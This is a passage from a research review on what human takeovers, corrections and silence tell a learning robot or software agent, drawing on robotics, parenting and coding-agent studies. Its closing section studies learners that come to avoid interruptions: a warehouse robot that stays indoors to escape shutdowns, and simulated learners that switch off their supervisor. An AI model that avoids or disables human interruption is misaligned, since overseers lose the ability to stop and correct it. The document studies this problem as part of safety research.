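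Suppose the coffee owner's own route is worth 3 to her, crossing the laptop is worth 1, and c is 1. If she is sure the arm will cross the laptop, she intervenes 84% of the time. If she thinks it is just as likely to go around, the expected value of letting it continue rises to 2 and she intervenes only 50% of the time. If she is sitting across the room and c is 3, she intervenes 16% of the time even when she is sure the arm will cross the laptop. RLIF's shortfall model includes a fixed tolerance but doesn't account for what she expects the arm to do.

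The learner can't observe Q, but it can do without it. If the person is noisily rational with β at 1, then

Q(a) − Q(b) = log P(she picks a) − log P(she picks b)

so a model of her choices can replace the values. MILE trains two neural networks together, one to predict what she would do and one to predict what she expects of the robot. Between them they have to account for the moments when she stepped in and also for those when she could have and didn't. A step she lets pass is evidence that the action she expected was nearly as good as her own. The robot then acts on the first network. MILE therefore copies her corrections, as the demonstration reading recommends, and treats the steps she let pass much as the limit reading does.

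On four simulated tasks, MILE did best or tied for best after a handful of supervised runs. But the simulated overseers stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. The test on a real robot arm, with a person using a game controller, is more convincing. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a tight hole. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while three methods based on imitation barely improved.

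Ten people then supervised the same arm. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a baseline that always predicted nobody would step in. That baseline is easy to beat, since these people intervened 30–40% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation. It can't describe someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

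### Reacting to a lack of progress

This kind of waiting seems to be common. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task to estimate the value of every situation and action.

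The robot's actions were almost equally good at the moments of takeover and at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. For all eight participants, takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen.

The researchers built a new model of the overseer from this finding. It measures progress as

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

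and steps in with a high probability when progress is below a threshold. The best fit to the recordings used a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the value has to drop and not merely stand still. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay takes off 1%. A robot 20 steps from the goal is then at 0.82, and a drop of 0.158 puts it level with a robot 41 steps away. That is a clear setback, such as dropping the object it was carrying.

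Participants' instructions may explain part of the result. The study's protocol describes them as intervening when the robot was unsuccessful or making "insufficient progress", and people who hear those words will watch for a lack of progress. Cai and colleagues told their five participants to step in only when the path on the screen looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. People given those instructions would probably take over less often out of impatience, regardless of what they would do in their own cars.

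The progress model also leaves most of the timing unexplained. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested three models on recordings that they had set aside:

| The simulated overseer steps in | Predicted interventions that really happened | Real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the true rate | 8% | 8% |
| When the current action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| When recent progress is poor | 18% | 61% |

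More than four in five of the best model's predictions were false alarms. Interventions are no easier to predict for software agents. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the best model trained on people's web sessions was right on 85% of steps, exactly as often as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Unlike the rule, the model did identify some of the interventions.

The progress model was a much better stand-in for people when comparing learning methods. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated overseers that followed the progress model produced the same ranking. Overseers that reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it did with real people, and random overseers did the same for HIL-SERL. A random ordering of six methods would match the human ranking only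 one time in 720, but that ranking is based on just four people. If the result holds up, it puts many published comparisons in doubt, including RLIF's and MILE's, because their simulated overseers reacted to the current action.

This finding is a problem for reading a takeover as a penalty. RLIF assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before the takeover, and on this evidence that step was usually no worse than any other. Spreading the penalty back to earlier steps takes a lot of data, and in the comparison with real people RLIF failed to learn in the time available.

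A different problem with the limit reading is that a limit defined only by position can't represent impatience. EIL marks a whole stretch of steps before the takeover as bad, which suits behavior that worsens gradually. But if the coffee arm gets stuck beside the laptop and its owner finally moves it along, the arm may infer that the place was forbidden, when she objected to how long it stayed there. To learn that, the arm would have to include its recent history in how it represents the situation.

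### Which movements prompt a correction

Wang and colleagues studied timing on a larger scale, with a real robot arm. Each of 120 people supervised the arm 64 times as it tried to put shapes into holes of matching colours. The researchers had aimed some of the movements slightly off target or at the wrong hole. People made 3,585 corrections in the arm's 7,435 attempts.

A neural network then learned to predict the first correction in each attempt from seven features of the arm's movement. One was optimality, which here meant how short a path the arm was taking. Others included whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole, how steadily it moved and how clearly its movement revealed its destination. The network predicted corrections better with all seven features than with optimality alone, especially when the data included late corrections. No single feature dominated, and removing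 the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions.

This arm followed smooth paths planned in advance, so it probably gave people few stalls to react to. That could explain why the last result seems to conflict with the importance of progress in the other study.

Wang and colleagues present optimality alone as the usual noisily rational account of corrections, but their result counts against a narrow version of that account. A person can be noisily rational about much more than path length, and a reward function that included the other features might have predicted her timing well. A learner that assumes people object only to inefficiency will misjudge when they step in, and probably why.

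Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, re-examined the same recordings and found 876 corrections in the first 90% of the planned movement, so about three-quarters of all the corrections came in the last tenth. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since a shape that is slightly off target looks fine until it is close to the hole. But people may also have waited because a late fix was easy and the arm might still have got it right. A learner using the limit reading should therefore be cautious, because an overseer who does not intervene during the first nine-tenths of a movement may only be reserving judgement.

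The participants also had unusual reasons to take care. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections in real time and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. The robot actually followed fixed paths, and everyone received the full bonus. People who believe they are training a robot may correct it more often, or more clearly, than people who only want the job done. Since every participant heard the same story, the recordings can't show how much it affected their corrections.

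### What the timing adds to the push

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer the person's goal. When a correction starts, the robot can detect where the person took hold of it and in which direction they first moved it. Adding the time of the intervention improved the robot's estimate of the goal when the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the movement, but made the estimate worse when those corrections were included.

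By the end of a correction, timing added nothing to the robot's guess about which hole was right, because people usually let go of the arm very close to it. The benefit of timing in this task is that the robot can start helping before the person finishes pushing. In the coffee case, however, the owner lets go somewhere beyond the laptop, which is not where she wants the cup to end up, so timing might still be useful after the push. Wang and colleagues expect something similar in more complex tasks, but they haven't tested it.

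Wang separates the two sources of information more sharply, by turning each into comparisons. To use when a person intervened, the learner assumes that things were getting steadily worse, so each moment before the intervention was better than the next. An alternative version lets the value rise to a peak before it falls. To use how she intervened, the learner assumes that her path was better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. In every case it looks for a value function that fits the comparisons:

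P(a is better than b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) ÷ σ)

where σ (sigma) is the amount of noise in people's judgements. Wang tested the results in two ways. The first was to infer the goal, scored by how far the robot's estimate differed from the correct one, with 0 as a perfect score. The second was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in.

| What the learner compares | Error in inferring the goal | Average error in the forecast |
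|---|---|---|
| When: value falls steadily | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| When: value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| How: her path and the planned one, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| How: the two paths as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |

How people corrected the robot best predicted what they wanted, and the lead-up to an intervention best predicted when they would act. A learner with a separate value function for each did about as well on each test as whichever of the two was better for that test. It worked equally well on people whose corrections it had never seen.

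Wang adapted MILE to learn values and compared it with this combined learner. The adapted version was significantly worse on both tests, and its estimates of the goal got even worse with unfamiliar people. When Wang shuffled the order of the values before the intervention, the forecasts of five out of six methods became less accurate. Both results support the view that people respond to a trend.

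These conditions favour the learner. It was given the correct goal during training, whereas a robot in somebody's kitchen would have to infer it. Every recording in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the method predicts how soon a person will step in, but not whether she will. Nobody has yet used these value functions to control a robot.

Still, the results favour modest versions of the readings. The point-by-point comparison located the goal while relying only on the weak form of the demonstration reading. For timing, comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one (an error of 0.159 against 0.216). A takeover seems to be better evidence about the last stretch of behaviour than about how to rank everything before it.

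### Worse than a demonstration

The strong form, in which the correction is what the robot should do, fares badly in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings. They scored each action by

steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

so that 1 is perfect. Full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. From a point 20 steps from the goal, a typical demonstrated action would leave about 38 steps to go, and a typical correction about 63.

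Part of the gap may exist because people act in haste when they rescue a robot. These participants also had to work from two camera views, with a controller that could move the gripper but not turn it. The measure may also widen the gap, because it magnifies small delays near the goal. A five-step delay doubles the count for a robot five steps from the goal but adds only 10% for one 50 steps away. If takeovers happened closer to the goal than most demonstrated actions, that alone would make their score worse.

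Other figures from the same recordings support the same conclusion, however. In 83% of takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further away. The person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Even the weak form is therefore unreliable for single steps. It may hold for a correction as a whole but fail for many of the movements within it, which is a reason to compare longer pieces of behaviour or to assume a lot of noise.

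Corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned. In the situations where people had intervened, the final policy favored different actions, which had higher values under the reference policy. People and the final policy both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, so the researchers conclude that the two had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A learner that copies both may end up mixing them incoherently. Some of the difference could also be because people were slow.

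All these scores measure how quickly an action leads to the goal, not whether it is what the person wants. By this standard, the coffee owner's detour around the laptop would be a poor correction, since the cup would arrive sooner going straight across. Teegavarapu and colleagues' results show that corrections are often clumsy at completing a task, but not how well they express a preference about the way a robot does it.

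### Using a correction as a hint

If corrections are clumsy but point in a useful direction, a robot can try what the person did and keep only the behavior that the task reward supports. Q-OIL encourages this exploration by adding a bonus for the steps a person controlled. The learner also copies those steps, with a small weight. As takeovers become rarer, steps with a bonus make up less of the data, and the bonus loses its influence.

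The method helped most on difficult tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues used it to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model that controlled two robot arms, and compared it with a method that also mixed copying and reinforcement learning but had no bonus. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of attempts with the bonus and 30% without it, though each figure comes from only ten attempts. Training on the backpack task also took 17 takeovers with the bonus, compared with 36 without it.

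In simulation, the researchers varied how good the corrections were. When the overseer was perfect, methods that imitate the overseer, such as HG-DAgger, did about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest overseers. A designer who doesn't know how skilled the overseers will be therefore has a good reason to treat corrections as hints. But the robot needs a separate measure of success to find out whether a hint was good, and the coffee arm has no such measure for its choice of route.

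### Novices and experienced operators

Overseers also differ. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to find out how much ground the robot would have covered.

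The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot of experience. Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot standing still near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to recover on its own, and one made a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds. The robot explored significantly more than it did alone after interventions by the two more experienced groups, but not after interventions by novices. In one tunnel, the robot did best without any help.

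An early takeover by a novice is therefore weaker evidence that the robot was failing. A learner that treats it as a penalty may unlearn a recovery that was about to work, and one that treats it as a limit will set the limit too strictly. Copying the novice's actions is no safer, because novices often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction. Giving their interventions less weight would make sense, but asking people how confident they are won't identify the novices. Among the 19 people who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2.

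Five experienced operators are too few to settle the matter, and Jiang and colleagues grouped people by self-reported experience. They also seem to have treated each person's four tunnels as independent observations in their statistical tests, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

Experience may affect when people intervene differently with software. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the coding agent work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. The two findings are compatible because the tunnel study allowed only one intervention per run, so it could measure how soon people stepped in but not how often. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens.

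The web study found four stable styles of intervention among its 20 participants. Some people hardly ever intervened. Some stepped in early, fixed one thing and handed control back, and others alternated with the agent throughout. The rest waited until late in the task and then usually finished it themselves. A late takeover can therefore mean different things from different people, and a learner that models only the average person will misinterpret many individuals. Training a separate predictor for each style generally helped, but it failed for the people who finished tasks themselves, perhaps because the data contained so few of their interventions.

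### Preferences that appear during the work

People often don't know what they want before the machine starts, although the formulas for inferring a reward function assume they do. In the web study, people asked an agent to buy toothpaste without specifying a brand, and thought about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, observed the same thing among professional designers. Twelve designers shared a drawing program with an agent for two days, and worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 exchanges. While watching the agent, they noticed preferences they hadn't considered before and expressed them by editing its work. They also completed parts of the job it hadn't reached yet, or copied an unfinished piece to develop separately, which changed who was doing what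 but didn't imply a complaint.

Penalizing the agent would mean blaming it for work that broke no rule at the time, as it would when requirements change partway through a job. Preferences that people form late also weaken the limit reading's inference from the steps they let pass. The toothpaste buyers didn't object to the brand earlier because they hadn't thought about it.

The designers' remarks offer some support for the message reading. In an earlier study with ten designers, one said she could tell where the agent needed her and wanted to "just jump in and show it". Several others wanted to make a change themselves so that the agent would understand what they meant. Nobody had asked them to teach the agent, but they knew it was meant to be a collaborator and that the researchers were asking about this kind of work.

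That first agent couldn't distinguish the designers' edits from its own and sometimes misinterpreted or undid them, so the designers avoided intervening further. A machine that misinterprets corrections may therefore receive fewer of them, which RLIF's scoring would count as an improvement.

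## Does a takeover show what a person wants, or what they think of the machine?

The owner of the coffee arm might grab it even if she has no objection to its route, because she doubts it can get the cup there. Similarly, when a girl struggles to put on a shoe, she and her father both want it on. If he puts it on for her, an observer learns little about how he likes shoes to be put on, and more about how likely he thought she was to succeed.

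### When parents take over

Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, describe this choice mathematically. At each moment the parent either lets the child try again or finishes the task. The parent doesn't know the child's chance of succeeding on a given try, so the model represents the parent's belief about it with two numbers, a and b:

expected chance of success = a ÷ (a + b)

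Each failure adds 1 to b, which lowers the expected chance. The value of letting the child continue is

V(continue) = −c + chance × S + (1 − chance) × V(after one more failure)

where c is the cost of waiting through another try and S is what it is worth for the child to succeed alone. Taking over has a fixed worth, T, which is lower than S because the child misses the learning and the sense of achievement. The parent takes over as soon as T exceeds the value of continuing. Since every failure makes the next try look less promising, this comes down to a simple rule, which is to take over when

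chance × (S − T) < c

Suppose a child really has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try. Four parents who all want the task done would behave quite differently:

| Parent | First estimate of the child's chance | Cost of a try (c) | Extra worth of the child's own success (S − T) | Failures before taking over | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 20% | 0.10 | 1 | 6 | 26% |
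| In a hurry | 20% | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | 64% |
| Doubts the child | 12.5% | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 51% |
| Values practice | 20% | 0.10 | 2 | 16 | 3% |

A parent could take over early because they are in a hurry or because they doubt the child, and someone who sees only the takeover can't tell which. The model also has no term for how the child does the task. If it describes parents correctly, their takeovers are evidence about their patience, their confidence in the child and how much they value practice, but not about which way of doing the task they prefer.

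Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents at a children's museum. The parents' four- and five-year-olds had to put on hockey clothes, a task with 11 steps, such as fastening a strap. The researchers measured how hard each step was by the average time it had taken 20 other children working alone. Half the parents first read a note saying that getting dressed teaches skills such as problem-solving. The other half read that it would help their child engage with the museum. Afterwards, the parents rated how capable their child was at putting on clothes, from one to five.

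Parents took over more when they rated the child as less capable, when the step was harder, and when the note hadn't mentioned learning. Parents who doubted their child took over more on hard steps, but difficulty made no detectable difference for parents who were confident in their child. The note about learning seemed to reduce takeovers mainly among the doubtful parents, although that interaction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

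Parents gave these ratings after the dressing, so a parent who had just fastened half the straps may have rated the child lower because of it. The model also needed some extreme settings to fit the data. It had to assume that a short note about learning raised the value of the child's own success from 1 to 21. For a step that usually took 20 seconds, it assumed that a parent who gave the top rating initially thought the child had a 1-in-20 chance of succeeding each second, while a parent who gave four out of five initially thought the chance was 1 in 400. The study is good evidence that these three considerations matter to parents, but weaker evidence that parents combine them the way the model does.

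In *The cognitive science of caregiving*, Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues summarise data from over 400 American parents. These parents often misjudged their child's ability and the benefits of letting the child try, so they took over when they didn't need to. Parents with lower incomes consistently took over more. The researchers are still investigating whether these parents see the downsides of waiting differently. If they do, a learner that took frequent takeovers as a sign of high standards would be wrong about people who were short of time.

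### What children conclude

Children also have to interpret a takeover. In an experiment published in 2021 and reported by The 74, an education news site, Julia Leonard, Allyson Mackey and others randomly assigned 90 four- and five-year-olds to three groups. An adult patiently taught one group to solve a puzzle. In another group, the adult let the children struggle briefly, then solved it for them. The children in the takeover group persisted less on a later task. Mackey's explanation was that a child in this position learns "that you didn't think they could do it".

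Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, tested this inference more directly in three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. In the first, the children solved six puzzles on a computer. The computer told every child that three answers were right, and then that a researcher had decided whether the child needed the correct answer to the next puzzle, a hint or no help. The decision was actually random. Across the three experiments, children who got help rated their own ability lower, enjoyed the puzzles less and thought they needed more assistance. A hint was about as discouraging as the answer, even though a hint leaves the child something to do.

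The effects were modest, and the procedure made the message nearly explicit, because the children heard beforehand that some of them would need help and others wouldn't. A wordless takeover might suggest less. Still, both studies fit the idea that children treat help as a message about their own ability. In the message reading described so far, a takeover is a message about what the overseer wants. A pragmatic learner could therefore correctly infer that a takeover meant something, but take it to be about the overseer's preferences when it was about the learner's ability.

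### Does a better robot get more patience?

The results with parents suggest that people would leave a competent robot alone for longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected this too in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people to each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half the people, the arm's planned path would have succeeded in 75% of attempts, and for the other half in 25%. The researchers used the same cover story as the larger study of correction timing, telling people that the arm was learning from their corrections.

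People corrected the competent arm sooner, after about 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 14.3 to 14.8 seconds for the incompetent one. When corrected, the competent arm had around 15% of its path left, and the incompetent arm had less than 5%. This difference appeared both when the arm moved efficiently and when it exaggerated its movements to reveal where it was going. The study reports no such difference for a third kind of movement, which hid the destination.

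According to the published figures, people also corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent arm's. They left 11.3% of the incompetent arm's failing attempts uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the competent arm's.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a robot that usually does well and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give one that usually does badly the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is a less likely explanation. People with the incompetent arm had far more correcting to do, but participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. The timing statistics treat each person's many corrections as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

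If the suggestion is right, people will start to correct faults they used to tolerate as a robot improves. A learner using the limit reading would then infer that its owner had become stricter about the task, when only her opinion of the robot had changed.

### What it means when nobody intervenes

When an overseer could intervene and doesn't, that is also evidence. Expert Intervention Learning relies on this when it treats the steps until shortly before a takeover as good enough. How far a learner can trust the lack of intervention depends on how often people miss failures and how often the machine fails.

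Wang and colleagues' published rates allow a direct calculation. Thirty people supervised each version of the arm, which gives 1,920 attempts per version:

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts heading for failure | 1,440 | 480 |
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 162 (11.3%) | 13 (2.8%) |
| Attempts heading for success | 480 | 1,440 |
| Successes that people left alone | 470 (98.0%) | 1,298 (90.2%) |
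| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 26% | 1% |

So silence would be a poor sign of success with the incompetent arm and an excellent one with the competent arm. But the study reports this share, which it calls the false omission rate, as 4.1% for the incompetent arm and 7.1% for the competent one, and therefore advises researchers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. Its definitions match those in the table, so the published rates are inconsistent. Averaging over people instead of pooling their attempts could change the results a little, but hardly from 26% to 4%.

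The appendix reports 1,411 corrections for the incompetent arm and 539 for the competent one, which helps to locate the error. The incompetent arm therefore had 509 uncorrected attempts. Only 480 attempts were going to succeed, so at least 29 of the uncorrected ones (5.7%) must have been failures, which is more than the published 4.1%.

The published rates also imply the wrong number of corrections, about 1,287 for the incompetent arm and 608 for the competent one. Swapping the two missed-correction rates, so that people missed 2.8% of the incompetent arm's failures and 11.3% of the competent arm's, gives about 1,409 and 568, which are much closer to the actual counts. The share of failures among uncorrected attempts is then about 8% for the incompetent arm and 4% for the competent one, nearly the published false omission rates in reverse. The published labels on both measures are therefore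 most likely reversed. If so, people missed more of the competent arm's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted because they expected people to trust it.

The figures for needless corrections may have a similar problem. In the study, competence had no significant effect on the share of corrections that were needless. Yet the published rates would put that share at about a quarter for the competent arm and below 1% for the incompetent one, a gap that should have been easy to detect. However, the number of corrections fits the rates better as published than if the two were swapped. Until the researchers clarify the data, the claim that people make needless corrections to competent robots is uncertain.

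Silence is a less reliable sign of success for the incompetent arm, whether the missed-correction rates are used with their labels as published or swapped. We would expect this even if the overseer treated both arms alike. Suppose she misses 5% of failures and needlessly corrects 5% of successes. When she is silent, an arm that fails three-quarters of the time has still failed in 14% of cases, and an arm that fails a quarter of the time has failed in 2%. Silence is therefore least reliable early in training, when the machine makes most of its mistakes.

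What a lack of intervention shows also depends on whether the person is watching. In the laptop example, the arm's model was that people interrupt 90% of unacceptable paths and 10% of acceptable ones. If the cup crosses the laptop and the owner does nothing, the probability that she minds drops from 0.50 to 0.10. If she watches only half the time, the same inaction lowers it only to 0.37.

### When silence means disapproval

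Some overseers respond only when they are pleased. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Trainers could press one key to reward a move, press another to punish it, or do nothing.

| Trainer's usual response | Correct move | Wrong move | Number |
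|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

The numbers add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so the numbers presumably count training sessions. In more than half of the 227 cases, silence was a sign of disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues built a learner that takes this into account. Let ε be the chance that the trainer misjudges a move, μ₊ the chance that she stays silent about a move she thinks is correct, and μ₋ the chance that she stays silent about one she thinks is wrong. Then

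P(silence | correct move) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 stays silent after 18% of correct moves and 82% of wrong ones. If a move was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, her silence lowers the probability that it was correct from 0.5 to 0.18. For a punishment-focused trainer, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence raises that probability to 0.82.

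The learner that used these formulas mastered the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated the trainer's responses as numerical rewards did so in 17% and 19%. In a second study, with people from dog-training forums, the researchers tested a version that inferred the trainer's habits instead of needing them specified in advance. Once it had fairly strong evidence of the right move in one situation, it compared the trainer's responses to right and wrong moves there and used the comparison to interpret her silence elsewhere. This version mastered the task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that didn't infer the trainer's habits.

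An overseer who steps in only when something is wrong resembles the punishment-focused trainers, who were very rare. But the dog trainers had a reward key, while the owner of the coffee arm can only intervene by hand, so the study doesn't show that her silence is likely to mean disapproval. It does suggest that the meaning of her silence could change if the manufacturer added a "well done" button. If she usually pressed it after a good delivery, not pressing it would be some evidence that she disapproved.

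Silence can also mean that a person is waiting for the learner to improve. In the earlier table, the parent who values practice watches up to 16 failed attempts before taking over, even though she approves of none of them. Someone who believes she is training a robot may do the same, so silence during a struggle is especially easy to misread.

### Interruptions of software agents

People who use software agents every day also change how they supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupt it in about 5% of turns when they have around ten sessions of experience, and in about 9% when they have more. Yet experienced users also give it more freedom. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The Decoder,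 reporting the same figures, says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", although the increase of four percentage points nearly doubles the rate.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. On this account, more frequent interruptions go with greater trust. An agent that took every interruption as a sign of distrust would misjudge its most committed users.

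The company also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product requires approval of each step unless the user changes the settings. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

These habits change what the agent can infer from silence. A user who approves each step has explicitly agreed to it, but if she has switched approvals off, her silence may only mean that she was doing something else. Half of Claude Code's turns last under about 45 seconds, but at the start of 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. It would be unwise to treat silence during such a long turn as continuous approval.

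Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Apparent reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

The last three reasons, which account for 19% of the interruptions, imply no fault in the agent's work. Even the largest group combines real corrections with information that the user hadn't supplied earlier. The list isn't complete, and Claude had only the record of each session. It could recognise a reason that the user had typed or that was clear from the context, but if a user stopped the agent out of unease and typed nothing, Claude could easily put the interruption in the wrong category.

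*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* asked people why they intervened, and their reasons included distrust. Some participants stopped the agent before it had made any mistake, particularly when a mistake would have been impossible to undo. They did this most often on tasks they had already had to repeat because of the agent's errors. An agent that attributed the interruption to its current step would miss the real cause, which might have occurred in the previous session.

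The same study also illustrates that not intervening can reveal little about what a person wants. One of its four groups of users let the agent carry out most tasks from start to finish. The recordings of this group available for training a predictor contained no interventions, so the researchers left the group out. An agent working for such a person can't tell whether she was happy with a task, because she would have done nothing either way.

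An agent can make some use of takeovers without knowing why they happened. The researchers added an intervention predictor to a web agent, which then asked the user to step in only when she seemed likely to do so anyway. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier version, though the comparison is rough because only four of the sixteen had used both. When an agent pauses to ask, the user can also explain whether she dislikes its choice or just doesn't trust it with her credit card.

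### When drivers switch the automation off

Drivers seldom have a chance to explain their takeovers, so Wang and Zhou's reviewers had to identify the planned manoeuvres from video and vehicle signals. A driver who switches off the assistance system to leave the motorway may trust it as much as ever. Another may brake because she thinks the system hasn't detected a slower car ahead, although it was about to brake too. Her takeover would be evidence that she wants to avoid a collision, which the designers already knew, and that she doubted the system would avoid one.

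Takeovers by safety drivers in test cars are harder to interpret because taking over is their job. Their employer may tell them to step in early, even if they wouldn't in their own cars. A car that learned only from their takeovers might therefore learn the company's attitude to risk and treat it as that of future passengers. The brief, standardised descriptions in California's disengagement reports are little help in distinguishing the company's attitude from the driver's own.

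### Adding distrust to the laptop case

On the limit reading, one push raised the probability that the owner minds having coffee above her laptop to 0.90. That figure assumed that people interrupt only 10% of acceptable paths. Suppose instead that half of all owners distrust the arm, and that those who distrust it interrupt 60% of acceptable paths. On average, people who don't mind the path then step in 35% of the time, and the probability after a push is

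0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.35) = 0.72

The arm needed at least 80% confidence to adopt a general rule to keep drinks away from electronics, so it would adopt the rule at 90% but not at 72%.

The push also raises the probability that this owner distrusts the arm from 0.50 to 0.60. A second push from her is less informative than it looks, because if distrust caused the first, it probably caused the second too. Two pushes over the laptop therefore bring the probability that she minds to 0.81, compared with 0.87 if the arm treated each push as coming from a new person drawn at random.

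This calculation is weakest in its assumption that distrustful people interrupt more. Parents who doubted their child did take over more, but the study of competent and incompetent arms doesn't clearly support the assumption, and users of coding agents seem to interrupt more as they come to trust the agent. One difference is that the coding users could also express doubt by approving each step in advance, while the parents and the arm's owner could not. An arm should therefore be careful about inferring distrust from its poor record or from how long someone has owned it.

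It can learn more from how the same owner behaves when there is nothing to object to. Suppose that after the push, the arm carries a cup across an empty part of the table, which is acceptable whether or not she minds coffee above her laptop:

| What has happened | Probability that she minds the laptop route | Probability that she distrusts the arm |
|---|---|---|
| She pushed the arm away from the laptop | 0.72 | 0.60 |
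| She then also grabbed it on the empty table | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| She instead let it cross the empty table | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| She let it cross the empty table twice | 0.83 | 0.23 |

If she also grabs the arm when the table is empty, the laptop was probably not the main reason for the first push. If she lets the arm cross the empty table undisturbed, the earlier push becomes stronger evidence about the laptop, and after two such crossings the evidence is strong enough for the arm to adopt the general rule. These figures assume that she was watching each time.

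## Does the reading decide whether a machine accepts being stopped?

The reading also gives the machine an incentive to accept interventions or avoid them. If the coffee arm counts each stop as a loss, as with the −1 reward in RLIF, it gets more reward by preventing stops. But a learner can acquire the same incentive without a penalty, because being stopped means missing the reward it would have earned by continuing.

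Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Fetching is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

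A learner with more options might disable the switch. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner that can switch off its supervisor. At one setting of the rewards, learners often switched her off if they lost reward when she stopped them. When she corrected them instead, the chance that they switched her off rounded to zero.

A learner that only copies people has no score for a stop to reduce, so the problem arises for learners that pursue reward.

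### Learning nothing from a stop

Orseau and Armstrong want the learner to end up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They call this safe interruptibility. In their model, an interruption is a temporary change to the robot's own policy, during which it carries out actions that someone else has chosen. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions then depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms move their estimates towards different targets:

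Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the learner actually takes

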